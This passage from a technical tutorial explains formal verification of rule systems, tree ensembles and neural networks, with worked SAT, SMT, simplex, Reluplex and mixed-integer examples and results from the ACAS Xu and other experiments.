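| Cruise | $\neg k \vee \neg o$, $\;\neg k \vee \neg f$, $\;k \vee o \vee f$ |
| Headlights | $\neg d \vee h$, $\;\neg h \vee d$ |
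| Two commands on | $b \vee w$, $\;b \vee k$, $\;w \vee k$ |

The last row works because at least two of three commands are on exactly when every pair contains one that is on.

Multiplying out the brackets, as we did for "warn", produces too many clauses for longer rules. A condition of the form $(p_1 \wedge q_1) \vee \dots \vee (p_{20} \wedge q_{20})$ expands to $2^{20}$ clauses, over a million. Real converters replace each bracket with a new variable, defined by a formula such as $u_1 \leftrightarrow p_1 \wedge q_1$. The same rule then takes 81 clauses and 20 extra variables, including both directions of the "exactly when".

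The search then runs as follows.

1. The solver looks for clauses in which all parts but one are false, because the remaining part must then be true. This is unit propagation. At the start, it finds none.
2. It makes a decision, which is a guess: $d$ is true. Propagation gives $h$.
3. It makes another decision: $b$ is true. Propagation gives $o$ and $c$ from the brake clauses, $\neg k$ from $\neg k \vee \neg o$, and $w$ from $w \vee k$.
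4. Now every part of $\neg w \vee \neg c \vee \neg b$ is false, which is a conflict.
5. The solver traces the conflict back to its causes. It needed $w$ because $k$ was off, $k$ was off because of $o$, and both $o$ and $c$ came from $b$. So $b$ alone leads to the conflict, and the solver adds the learned clause $\neg b$.
6. The learned clause doesn't depend on $d$, so the solver undoes both decisions and returns to the start. This is a backjump.
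7. With $b$ false, propagation gives $w$ and $k$ from the query clauses, and then $\neg o$ and $\neg f$ from $k$. Every part of $\neg w \vee o \vee f$ is now false. No decisions remain to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

A solver that tried every case would go through the braking argument twice, once for darkness and once for daylight. With twenty irrelevant facts like $d$, it could repeat the argument about a million times. With the learned clause, it goes through the argument only once. A learned clause always follows from the clauses already present, so adding it never removes a solution.

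### Numeric thresholds

In a real vehicle, "close" is a comparison such as "distance below 30 metres". An SMT solver handles this by combining a SAT solver with a procedure for linear arithmetic. The SAT solver treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable, and the arithmetic procedure checks whether the chosen inequalities can hold together. If the SAT solver makes "distance < 30" true and "distance < 50" false, the arithmetic procedure rejects the combination and returns the clause "not distance < 30, or distance < 50", which the SAT solver adds like any other learned clause. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuralSAT, a neural network verifier with this architecture.

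Boundaries between rules are a good place to look for missing cases. If one rule brakes for an obstacle at less than 30 metres and another warns for an obstacle at more than 30, the missing-case query is satisfiable at a distance of exactly 30 metres. A random test is unlikely to hit that value.

Linear arithmetic also covers a rule such as "brake if the distance in metres is less than twice the speed in metres per second". But braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and linear arithmetic does not allow a variable to be multiplied by itself. A table that lists a safe distance for each range of speeds can keep the rule within linear arithmetic.

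If every rule only compares single quantities with constants, no arithmetic procedure is necessary. For a quantity with thresholds 10, 30 and 50, their order is fully encoded by two clauses, "below 10 implies below 30" and "below 30 implies below 50".

### Decision trees and ensembles

Each test in a decision tree compares one input with a constant. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf with a fixed output, and the inputs that reach the leaf form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input.

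A single decision tree is easy to verify. To prove a property of the form "inputs in this region give outputs in that range", we check that every leaf whose box overlaps the region has an output in the range. With 1,000 leaves and 10 inputs, this takes at most 10,000 interval comparisons. Checking monotonicity means comparing two runs of the tree, so we have to check pairs of leaves, but a computer can still check a million pairs quickly.

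In practice, people usually combine many trees by adding or averaging their outputs, so checking each tree separately is not enough. Suppose one tree returns 5 for $x < 3$ and 1 otherwise, and another returns 5 for $x \ge 6$ and 1 otherwise. Each can reach 5, but their sum never exceeds 6, because no $x$ is both below 3 and at least 6. An exact verifier has to determine which leaves can occur together. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have $8^{100} = 2^{300}$ combinations of leaves, the same as the number of on-off patterns of an ACAS Xu network.

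Verifying an ensemble is NP-hard, because an ensemble can encode any propositional formula. For the clause $p \vee q \vee r$, we build a four-leaf tree that tests $p$, then $q$, then $r$, and returns 1 as soon as one of them is true and 0 if none is. With one such tree for each of $m$ clauses, the sum of their outputs can reach $m$ exactly when some input makes all the clauses true. The test "$p \ge 0.5$" turns every number into true or false, so we don't need the extra construction that excluded inputs such as 0.4 for ReLU networks.

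The boxes simplify one part of the problem because, if every two boxes in a collection overlap, they all share a common point, which is not true of shapes in general. A verifier can therefore draw a graph with one node per leaf, link leaves from different trees whose boxes overlap, and look for cliques (sets of nodes that are all linked to each other) with one leaf from each tree. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) credits this approach to Chen and colleagues, who used it to speed up robustness checks. Kantchelian and colleagues had earlier translated the problem into mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear expression while some variables must be whole numbers. A later method that combines integer programming with an SMT solver has checked ensembles of 800 trees for sensitivity, which is roughly whether changes to certain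 inputs can change the output.

According to *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, all earlier work on ensembles dealt with robustness or sensitivity. The paper instead checks physical requirements on models that predict how far the ground moves sideways in an earthquake. Someone who understands soil has to write these requirements, whereas robustness queries are easy to generate from any dataset.

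In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), verification took from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and the time grew exponentially with the size of the model. Boosted ensembles, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, took less time than random forests, whose trees are trained separately. But the number and depth of the trees also differed between methods, so boosting itself may not be the cause. The models that were fastest to verify were also less robust.

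### Binarised networks

A binarised network is a neural network whose weights are $+1$ or $-1$ and whose neurons output 0 or 1. This saves memory and power, so such networks suit small embedded devices. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, write each neuron as

$$y \leftrightarrow (w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b \ge 0),$$

where the bias $b$ is a whole number. For the weights $+1, -1, +1$ and bias $-1$, the neuron is on when $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 \ge 1$. Since $x_2$ is 0 or 1, we can replace $-x_2$ with $\neg x_2 - 1$, which gives

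$$y \leftrightarrow (x_1 + \neg x_2 + x_3 \ge 2).$$

So the neuron is on when at least two of the three statements are true. Every neuron in a binarised network can be translated into a condition of this kind. The translation is exact, with no rounding, unlike the usual treatment of a floating-point network as a function on real numbers.

A robustness property also contains a counting constraint, such as "at most five of the input bits differ from the original". Its negation combines this constraint with the condition that the output changes.

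Deciding whether a binarised network can produce a given output is still NP-complete. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves this with values of $-1$ and $+1$ instead of 0 and 1. A neuron that computes the sign of $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 2$ returns $-1$ only if all three inputs are $-1$, so it acts as an "or". A layer of such neurons can represent the clauses of any formula.

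The counts are awkward to encode for a SAT solver that accepts only clauses. The neuron above needs six clauses, but a neuron with 100 inputs that is on when at least 50 are true needs about $2 \times 10^{29}$ if we write them out directly. Helper variables that keep a running count avoid this growth, but Yang and colleagues note that a network with a few hundred neurons can still produce millions of variables and clauses.

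Their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, keeps each neuron as a single constraint. It tracks how many of the neuron's inputs are true and how many are undecided, and uses these counts to propagate. Suppose the neuron above must be off and the solver decides that $x_3$ is true. At most one of the three statements may hold, so $x_1$ must be false and $x_2$ true. If another clause forbids that combination, the solver learns $\neg x_3$, just as it learned $\neg b$ for the brakes.

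Yang and colleagues tested the solver on 960 robustness queries. A counterexample exists for 835 of them, and the network is robust in the other 125. They gave each solver 500 seconds for each of the 125 and required a proof certificate.

| Solver | How it represents a neuron | Solved (of 125) | Solved and certificate checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | Clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | Linear inequalities over 0 and 1 | 123 | 67 |
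| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | One constraint per neuron | 125 | 124 |

CryptoMiniSat-BNN took 16 seconds on average. Without certificates, it solved all 960 queries within 75 seconds each, while MiniSatCS, an earlier solver that also has built-in support for neurons, took up to 309 seconds. Yang and colleagues say existing solving methods can handle only toy-sized networks, with hundreds of neurons in a few layers, although they say MiniSatCS has reached thousands of neurons.

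Finding a single counterexample reveals little about a network when most queries have one. Because the inputs are bits, a program can also estimate the number of counterexamples. It adds random constraints that each cut the set of solutions roughly in half, until few enough remain to list. If 40 remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is $40 \times 2^{20}$, about 42 million. Yang and colleagues obtained such estimates, with certificates, for 832 of the 960 queries within a limit of 5,000 seconds per query. Each estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number.

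*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) uses integer programming, which handles several measures of distance between inputs more easily. For the neuron above, the inequalities $2y \le x_1 + \neg x_2 + x_3 \le 1 + 2y$ are exact when $y$ is 0 or 1. But integer-programming solvers first let $y$ take any value between 0 and 1, and a fractional $y$ can then satisfy both inequalities. Over several layers, this makes the bounds very loose. Kim and Luedtke tighten the bounds one layer at a time, partly by finding neurons that cannot switch under the allowed perturbation and replacing them with constants. Within a time limit, their method can verify networks against larger perturbations than earlier integer-programming methods could.

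Nobody has yet shown that exact verification works for the larger binarised networks in VNN-COMP 2026, which are of practical size. The benchmark has three such networks for recognising traffic signs, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. The most accurate classified 96.45% of the German test images correctly. For each network, the benchmark's designers chose three images and five perturbation sizes, giving 45 queries in total, each with a limit of 480 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tool, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples for 36 queries and that no tool proved robustness for any. Few or none of the remaining nine may have robust answers to prove. α,β-CROWN computes bounds on the neurons' values and does not use a clause encoding, so its result does not show how a specialised SAT solver would have performed.

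### When the deployed engine differs from the formula

The formula for the braking rules assumes that every rule whose condition holds takes effect. Many rule engines instead go through the rules in order and stop at the first match, or give each rule a priority.

Suppose the vehicle uses the original three rules in an engine that stops at the first match. If the order is brake, warn, cruise, the engine never brakes and warns together, so the conflict that the solver found cannot occur. This false alarm wastes some time but does no harm. If someone puts the warning rule first, a close obstacle combined with a sensor fault triggers the warning and the engine stops before it reaches the brake rule, so the vehicle doesn't brake. Yet the solver would have proved from $R$ that the vehicle always brakes for a close obstacle, because $R \wedge o \wedge c \wedge \neg b$ is unsatisfiable.

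The order has to be part of the formula. In a first-match engine, a rule takes effect when its own condition holds and no earlier condition does. With the warning rule first, the brake rule becomes

$$b \leftrightarrow (o \wedge c) \wedge \neg((o \wedge \neg c) \vee f),$$

which simplifies to $o \wedge c \wedge \neg f$. The query for a close obstacle without braking is now satisfiable, and the solver returns the fault. An engine that applies rules repeatedly and changes the facts as it goes needs a formula for several steps, and if its memory has no limit, the question may not be decidable at all.

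Some decision tree libraries send a missing value down a default branch, but a formula over real numbers can't represent one. If the product can receive missing values, the encoding needs an extra Boolean variable to mark them and must apply the library's default-branch rule.

It is safest to generate the formula from the file that the deployed engine loads, including the priorities, rather than from the written requirements. Running each counterexample through the engine exposes false alarms. Comparing the engine with the formula on many ordinary inputs can catch false proofs. These inputs should include cases where several rules apply at once, because rule order matters in those cases.

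## Deciding properties of ReLU networks exactly

Linear real arithmetic can describe a ReLU network, but propositional logic cannot, because the network's inputs and neuron values are real numbers. Once the network and the negated property are written in linear real arithmetic, several kinds of solver can decide exactly whether the property holds.

### Translating the network layer by layer

The translation gives every neuron two variables, $z$ for its input and $h$ for its output. If the neuron has weights $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and bias $b$, and the previous layer outputs $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the neuron's formula is

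$$z = b + a_1p_1 + \dots + a_mp_m \;\wedge\; \big((z \le 0 \wedge h = 0) \vee (z > 0 \wedge h = z)\big).$$

The "or" is the choice between two linear cases described earlier. A neuron without an activation function, which is common in the output layer, needs only the equation. Bollig shows by induction on the number of layers that the formulas of all the neurons, joined by "and", hold for exactly the values that the network computes.

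The extra variables keep the formula short, at about one term per weight. The formula for an ACAS Xu network has 610 variables and 300 "or"s. If we replaced each $h$ with its definition in terms of the network's inputs, every neuron's expression would contain a copy of every expression in the layer before, and the formula would grow exponentially with depth.

Many other layers fit the same scheme. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, list convolutions, average pooling, shortcut connections and, after training, batch normalisation as linear. Max-pooling outputs the largest of several values, so it is piecewise linear like ReLU, with one linear case per value.

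The following network from Bollig's notes is small enough to solve completely:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

This network has the same structure as the one in the earlier sections that only approximates the larger of two numbers, but it computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ exactly. The last two terms add up to $x_2$, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ equals $x_2$ when $x_2$ is positive and $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ equals $x_2$ when it is negative. The first term adds the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, if it does.

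Suppose we want to prove that $y$ is at most 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. A counterexample would have to satisfy

$$0 \le x_1 \le 1 \;\wedge\; 0 \le x_2 \le 1 \;\wedge\; z_1 = x_1 - x_2 \;\wedge\; z_2 = x_2 \;\wedge\; z_3 = -x_2$$
$$\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{3} \big((z_i \le 0 \wedge h_i = 0) \vee (z_i > 0 \wedge h_i = z_i)\big) \;\wedge\; y = h_1 + h_2 - h_3 \;\wedge\; y > 1.$$

### The two linear problems

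Three neurons that can each be on or off have eight combinations, but the region already settles two of the neurons. Since $x_2$ is never negative, the second neuron outputs $x_2$ unchanged and the third always outputs 0. Neurons like these are stable. The first neuron's input $x_1 - x_2$ ranges from $-1$ to 1, so this neuron is unstable, meaning that it can be on or off within the region. Writing $z$ and $h$ for its input and output, we are left with

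$$z = x_1 - x_2, \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad y = h + x_2.$$

If the neuron is on, then $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $h = x_1 - x_2$, so $y = x_1$. The linear problem is to maximise $x_1$ subject to $0 \le x_2 \le x_1 \le 1$, and the maximum is 1.

If the neuron is off, then $x_1 \le x_2$ and $h = 0$, so $y = x_2$. The maximum of $x_2$ subject to $0 \le x_1 \le x_2 \le 1$ is also 1.

Neither case allows $y > 1$, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the property holds. Adding the ranges of $h$ and $x_2$, as the crude relaxation described earlier does, would only give an upper bound of 2 on $y$.

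The property $y \le 1$ is violated only when $y > 1$, but many linear programming solvers accept only non-strict inequalities such as $y \ge 1$. Because $y$ can equal 1, a solver given $y \ge 1$ might return the point (1, 0), where $y = 1$ and the property holds. Maximising $y$ and comparing the maximum with the limit avoids this, as does using a solver that supports strict inequalities. If the limit were 0.9, the point (1, 0) would be a real counterexample.

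### An SMT solver with simplex

A general SMT solver can take the full formula unchanged. Its SAT part chooses a case for each neuron, and its arithmetic part then checks the resulting linear constraints, usually with the simplex method.

Simplex stores a value, a lower limit and an upper limit for each variable, along with a table of equations. The variables on the left of the equations are called basic. Simplex can directly change only the variables on the right, and the equations then determine the basic ones. When a basic variable is outside its limits, simplex looks for a variable on the right of its equation that can move in the direction needed without breaking its own limits. It then rearranges the equation to swap the two variables, which is called a pivot, and sets the variable that was outside its limits to an allowed value. If there is no such variable on the right, the constraints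 contradict each other.

When the unstable neuron is on, the equations are $y = x_1$ and $z = x_1 - x_2$, with $z \ge 0$ and $y > 1$. Simplex runs as follows.

1. All variables start at 0, so $y$ is too small.
2. Raising $x_1$ would raise $y$. The pivot turns $y = x_1$ into $x_1 = y$, and the other equation becomes $z = y - x_2$. Simplex sets $y$ slightly above 1.
3. Now $x_1$ is also slightly above 1, which is over its limit. The only variable on the right of its equation is $y$, which cannot go down. The case has no solution.

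The case in which the neuron is off fails in the same way, with $x_2$ in place of $x_1$.

If the two stable neurons aren't identified first, the solver starts with eight combinations. Suppose it first tries the third neuron as on, which requires $-x_2 > 0$. Simplex finds that this contradicts $x_2 \ge 0$, so the SAT part adds the clause "the third neuron is off", which removes four of the eight combinations. That leaves at most four linear problems, compared with two when the stable neurons are identified first. In two of these four, the second neuron is off, which is possible only at $x_2 = 0$.

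This procedure also proves that the problem is decidable, because there are finitely many cases and simplex, with a suitable pivot rule, settles each in finitely many steps. But an ACAS Xu network has $2^{300}$ cases, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues observed that solvers which treat each ReLU as an ordinary "or" show exponential growth in practice and can handle only very small networks.

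Formulas that alternate "for all" and "there exists" need another procedure. Bollig uses automata that read real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits, with one row of digits per variable. One automaton checks an addition digit by digit, tracking the carry, and another compares two numbers. The procedure combines these automata as the formula combines its parts. An "or" becomes a union, a "not" becomes a complement, and a "there exists" deletes the variable's row. A formula without free variables is true if the final automaton accepts at least one input. Applying a "not" after a "there exists" can enlarge the automaton exponentially.

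### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex avoids most of the splitting by extending the simplex method to ReLU constraints. Simplex already allows variables to violate their bounds temporarily and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex treats $z$ and $h$ as separate variables, allows them to violate the ReLU constraint temporarily, and repairs the pair later.

Suppose we want to know whether $y$ can be at least 0.5 in the earlier max network, which has the equations $z = x_1 - x_2$ and $y = h + x_2$.

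1. All variables start at 0, so $y$ is too small. Reluplex pivots $y$ with $h$, which gives $h = y - x_2$, and sets $y$ to 0.5. Now $h$ is 0.5 as well.
2. Every linear constraint holds, but $z$ is 0 and $h$ is 0.5, which no ReLU neuron would produce.
3. Reluplex repairs the pair by raising $z$ to 0.5. Since $z$ is basic, it first pivots $z$ with $x_1$, which gives $x_1 = z + x_2$. Now $x_1$ is 0.5.
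4. All constraints hold, and the answer is "satisfiable", with $x_1 = 0.5$, $x_2 = 0$ and $y = 0.5$.

Reluplex found this solution without ever splitting on whether the neuron is on or off.

Repairs alone cannot prove that $y$ never exceeds 1. The linear constraints allow $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0.5$, $h = 0.7$ and $y = 1.2$, but then $z$ is $-0.5$ and the pair disagrees. Lowering $h$ to 0 repairs the pair but reduces $y$ to 0.5, which is too small. Raising $z$ to 0.7 instead requires values such as $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, which make $y$ exactly 1, still too small. Increasing $h$ to fix this breaks the pair again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits on that neuron when the count reaches a threshold. Katz and colleagues found by experiment that a threshold of five worked well. In this example, the split produces the same two linear problems as before, and neither has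 a solution.

The threshold guarantees that Reluplex stops. Reluplex can repair each pair only a limited number of times before splitting, and once it has split on every neuron, only linear problems remain. Katz and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete when it uses exact arithmetic.

Like a SAT solver, Reluplex can undo several splits at once when it traces a contradiction back to an earlier split. It also tightens the variable bounds during the search, which often shows that a neuron is stable and needs no split.

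Katz and colleagues expected the same mechanism to work for other piecewise-linear layers, such as max-pooling. Marabou, which succeeded Reluplex in 2019, supports such layers and also keeps the activation constraints inside simplex until a split is necessary.

### Mixed-integer programming

In mixed-integer programming, an unstable neuron needs one whole-number variable, $a$, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If $l$ and $u$ are lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input $z$, with $l < 0 < u$, four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

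$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

When $a = 0$, the third inequality becomes $h \le 0$, which together with $h \ge 0$ gives $h = 0$. The fourth becomes $h \le z - l$, which already holds because $z \ge l$. When $a = 1$, the fourth becomes $h \le z$, which together with $h \ge z$ gives $h = z$. The third becomes $h \le u$, which also holds already.

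Stable neurons need no integer variable, because one can write $h = z$ or $h = 0$ directly. The number of integer variables therefore equals the number of unstable neurons (*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, 2026).

In the max network, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the inequalities are

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge x_1 - x_2, \qquad h \le a, \qquad h \le x_1 - x_2 + 1 - a.$$

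To maximise $y = h + x_2$, the solver first lets $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation has a maximum of 1.5, at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ with $a = h = 0.5$. The bound is too weak to prove the property, so the solver branches on $a$. The maximum is 1 for both $a = 0$ and $a = 1$, so the true maximum is 1.

The bounds $l$ and $u$ strongly affect the relaxation. If we had used $-1000$ and $1000$, the four inequalities would still describe the neuron exactly, but the relaxation would allow $y$ to reach 501. On a network with many unstable neurons, loose bounds prevent the solver from discarding cases early. Sälzer and Lange (2022) note in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that finite bounds are only guaranteed to exist in general if the property limits every input.

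Tjeng and colleagues measured how much the bounds affect verification time. Their verifier checked whether any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could make a network misclassify an image of a handwritten digit. With separate bounds $l$ and $u$ for each neuron, it took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they replaced the two bounds with $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $-l$ and $u$, it took 4,598 seconds.

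They also compared networks of different sizes and training methods on the same task.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained with proved bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, trained with proved bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
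| Fully connected, two hidden layers | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The slowest network has only 500 ReLUs, but more than half of them are unstable. The large convolutional network has almost a hundred times as many ReLUs and took about a seventh of the time, so the total size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain the differences in time, because the verifier could rule out more of the ten digits before the main search on some networks than on others. The time limit of 1,200 seconds per image also lowers the average times of the slower networks.

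For the first network in the table, Tjeng and colleagues found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. A strong search for bad inputs had found counterexamples for only 4.11%, so it missed some that were within the allowed distance.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

All three procedures eventually split into cases because a ReLU network can encode propositional logic. Sälzer and Lange show that a single hidden layer is enough for this. They start from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-literal clauses can be true.

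Take a formula with four variables and three clauses:

$$(X_2 \vee X_3 \vee X_4) \wedge (X_1 \vee \neg X_3 \vee \neg X_4) \wedge (\neg X_1 \vee \neg X_2 \vee X_4)$$

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Its output is a reward minus a penalty:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \tfrac12)\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_2 - x_3 - x_4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_4 - x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_4 - 1)$$

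The reward for each input is its distance from ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. The total reward is therefore at most 2, and it is 2 only if every input is 0 or 1. Each clause contributes one penalty term. When the inputs are 0 or 1, this term is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For example, the clause $X_1 \vee \neg X_3 \vee \neg X_4$ is false only when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_3 = x_4 = 1$, which is also the only case where $x_3 + x_4 - x_1 - 1$ is positive.

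So $y$ can reach 2 if and only if some assignment makes all three clauses true. The inputs (0, 1, 1, 0) give 2 because they satisfy the formula. The inputs (0, 1, 1, 1) violate the second clause and give 1. The inputs (0.4, 0, 1, 0) incur no penalty, but the first input adds a reward of only 0.1, so the total is 1.6.

For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the network has $2n + m$ ReLUs. Proving that $y$ always stays below $n/2$ is equivalent to proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. This property is as simple as property 1 of ACAS Xu, which also bounds a single output over a box of inputs.

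Proving the problem NP-complete also requires showing that whenever a counterexample exists, there is short evidence for it. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself as evidence, because one can check it by running the network. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in this argument, since a real number can have endlessly many digits and nobody had shown that a short counterexample always exists. They instead use the on-off pattern of the neurons, as described earlier. Fixing this pattern leaves a linear problem with fractions as coefficients, and if such a problem is solvable, it has a solution made of reasonably short fractions. So whenever a property fails, there is a short counterexample that one can write down exactly, which also fills the gap in the original argument.

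Even severe restrictions on the network do not remove the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard in each of these cases:

- All weights and biases come from three values, one negative, one positive and zero.
- All weights and biases come from two values, $-c$ and $c$, if the property may be any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and".
- Every neuron has at most two inputs with non-zero weights, and all neurons are ReLUs.

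Verification therefore remains hard in the worst case even when a network is compressed so that its weights are only $-1$, 0 and 1. The problem stays in NP for all piecewise-linear activation functions, so replacing ReLU with another of them does not move it to a harder complexity class.

### The 2017 experiment on ACAS Xu

Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The developers of ACAS Xu had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues went beyond such tests by using Reluplex to check ten properties on the prototype ACAS Xu networks.

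| Property | Requirement | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score of "clear of conflict" at most 1500 | Holds for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 h for the 41 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Holds for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 h |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | Holds for 42 networks | 7.8 h |
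| 4 | Intruder ahead and flying away more slowly: same requirement | Holds for 42 networks | 3.5 h |
| 5 | Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | Holds for 1 network | 5.4 h |
| 6 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | Holds for 1 network | 50 h |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timeout on 1 network | not reported |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by 1 network | 11 h |
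| 9 | Near intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | Holds for 1 network | 28 h |
| 10 | Distant intruder, in a narrower region than property 6: "clear of conflict" | Holds for 1 network | 5.5 h |

Reluplex proved the property for 130 of 171 network-property pairs, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on 5. The solved pairs took about ten days of computing in total. One of the timeouts was on property 7, probably in part because that property covers the entire input range of its network.

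The violations of property 2 were acceptable, as described earlier, but the violation of property 8 was a defect because the network gave different advice from the lookup table it was supposed to replace. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Reluplex examined only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. For property 1, it made about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, or some 37,000 per network, while the 300 ReLUs in each network have $2^{300}$ on-off patterns. The maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested for each property, ranged from 21 to 69, far below 300. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds on the variables determined the state of the rest.

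They also tested local robustness around five arbitrary points on one network. At one point, they found a counterexample when each input could change by up to 0.05, but proved that none exists for changes of up to 0.025. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. A larger region usually contains more unstable neurons, so proof time can rise steeply with the region's size.

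Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simpler queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours. Each query tested whether a particular output could reach a given value, and the answer was always yes.

| Solver | Type | Solved (of 8) | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | SMT | 0 | – |
| Z3 | SMT | 0 | – |
| Yices | SMT | 2 | 1 and 37 s |
| MathSat | SMT | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 s |
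| Gurobi | Mixed-integer | 3 | 1 s each |
| Reluplex | SMT with ReLU support | 8 | 2 to 93 s |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of built-in support for ReLU and their slow arithmetic on exact fractions. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it solved, but timed out whenever it had to split cases.

The comparison shows that a specialised solver could handle networks that general solvers could not, but it is weak evidence against mixed-integer programming. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison did not measure how well a solver proves that a property holds. The Gurobi encoding also used a "very large" constant in place of the bounds $l$ and $u$, which makes the relaxation loose, although Gurobi may have tightened some of the constants itself.

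Later that year, Tjeng and colleagues reported the opposite result. Their mixed-integer verifier, which used tight bounds, was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes a network misclassify a handwritten digit. They took the Reluplex times from another paper, so the exact factor is uncertain, but different hardware is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Today's tools are much faster than either, mainly because they compute better bounds before and during the search.

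### What such a proof covers

These procedures prove properties of a function on exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds its calculations. For the max network, a computer could in principle return a value slightly above 1 even though the true maximum is 1, so a property that holds without any margin needs particular care. Reluplex also calculated with rounded numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues state that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

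The proof also covers only the stated region and the exact weights in the formula. For ACAS Xu, the 41 proofs of property 1 do not establish whether the other four networks have the property.

Retraining the network that violated property 8 changes its weights, so any earlier proofs of properties 1, 3 and 4 for that network no longer apply and must be redone.

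## Making exact verification fast enough: bounds and branching

An exact verifier for an ACAS Xu network can't try all $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, but it can discard a whole group of them at once if quickly computed bounds show that the output stays within the limit for every pattern in the group. The fastest tools spend most of their computation on these bounds and split a group into smaller cases only where the bounds are too loose.

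### Three bounds for the max network

On inputs between 0 and 1, the network that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has one unstable neuron:

$$z = x_1 - x_2, \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad y = h + x_2$$

We want to prove that $y$ is at most 1.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The lowest value of $z$ is $0 - 1 = -1$ and the highest is $1 - 0 = 1$, so $h$ lies between 0 and 1. Adding $x_2$, which also lies between 0 and 1, gives an upper bound of 2 on $y$. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The bound is too high because it combines $h = 1$, which requires $x_2 = 0$, with $x_2 = 1$.

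Linear bounds preserve the link between $h$ and $x_2$. If $z$ ranges from $l$ to $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, the graph of ReLU lies inside the triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The top edge of this triangle gives

$$h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

For $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ this is $h \le (z+1)/2$. Substituting it into the output gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + x_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 1}{2} \le 1.5.$$

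The mixed-integer encoding gave the same 1.5 when its on-off variable could take fractional values, because that relaxation describes the same triangle. But here we needed no linear programming solver, because we can maximise a linear expression over a box by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its upper limit and each with a negative coefficient to its lower limit.

The third method splits the neuron into two cases. As in the exact procedures, $y$ equals $x_1$ in one case and $x_2$ in the other. Both are at most 1, which proves the property.

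Splitting helps only if it tightens the bounds. With the neuron on, interval arithmetic still puts $h$ between 0 and 1 and still returns 2.

### Branch and bound

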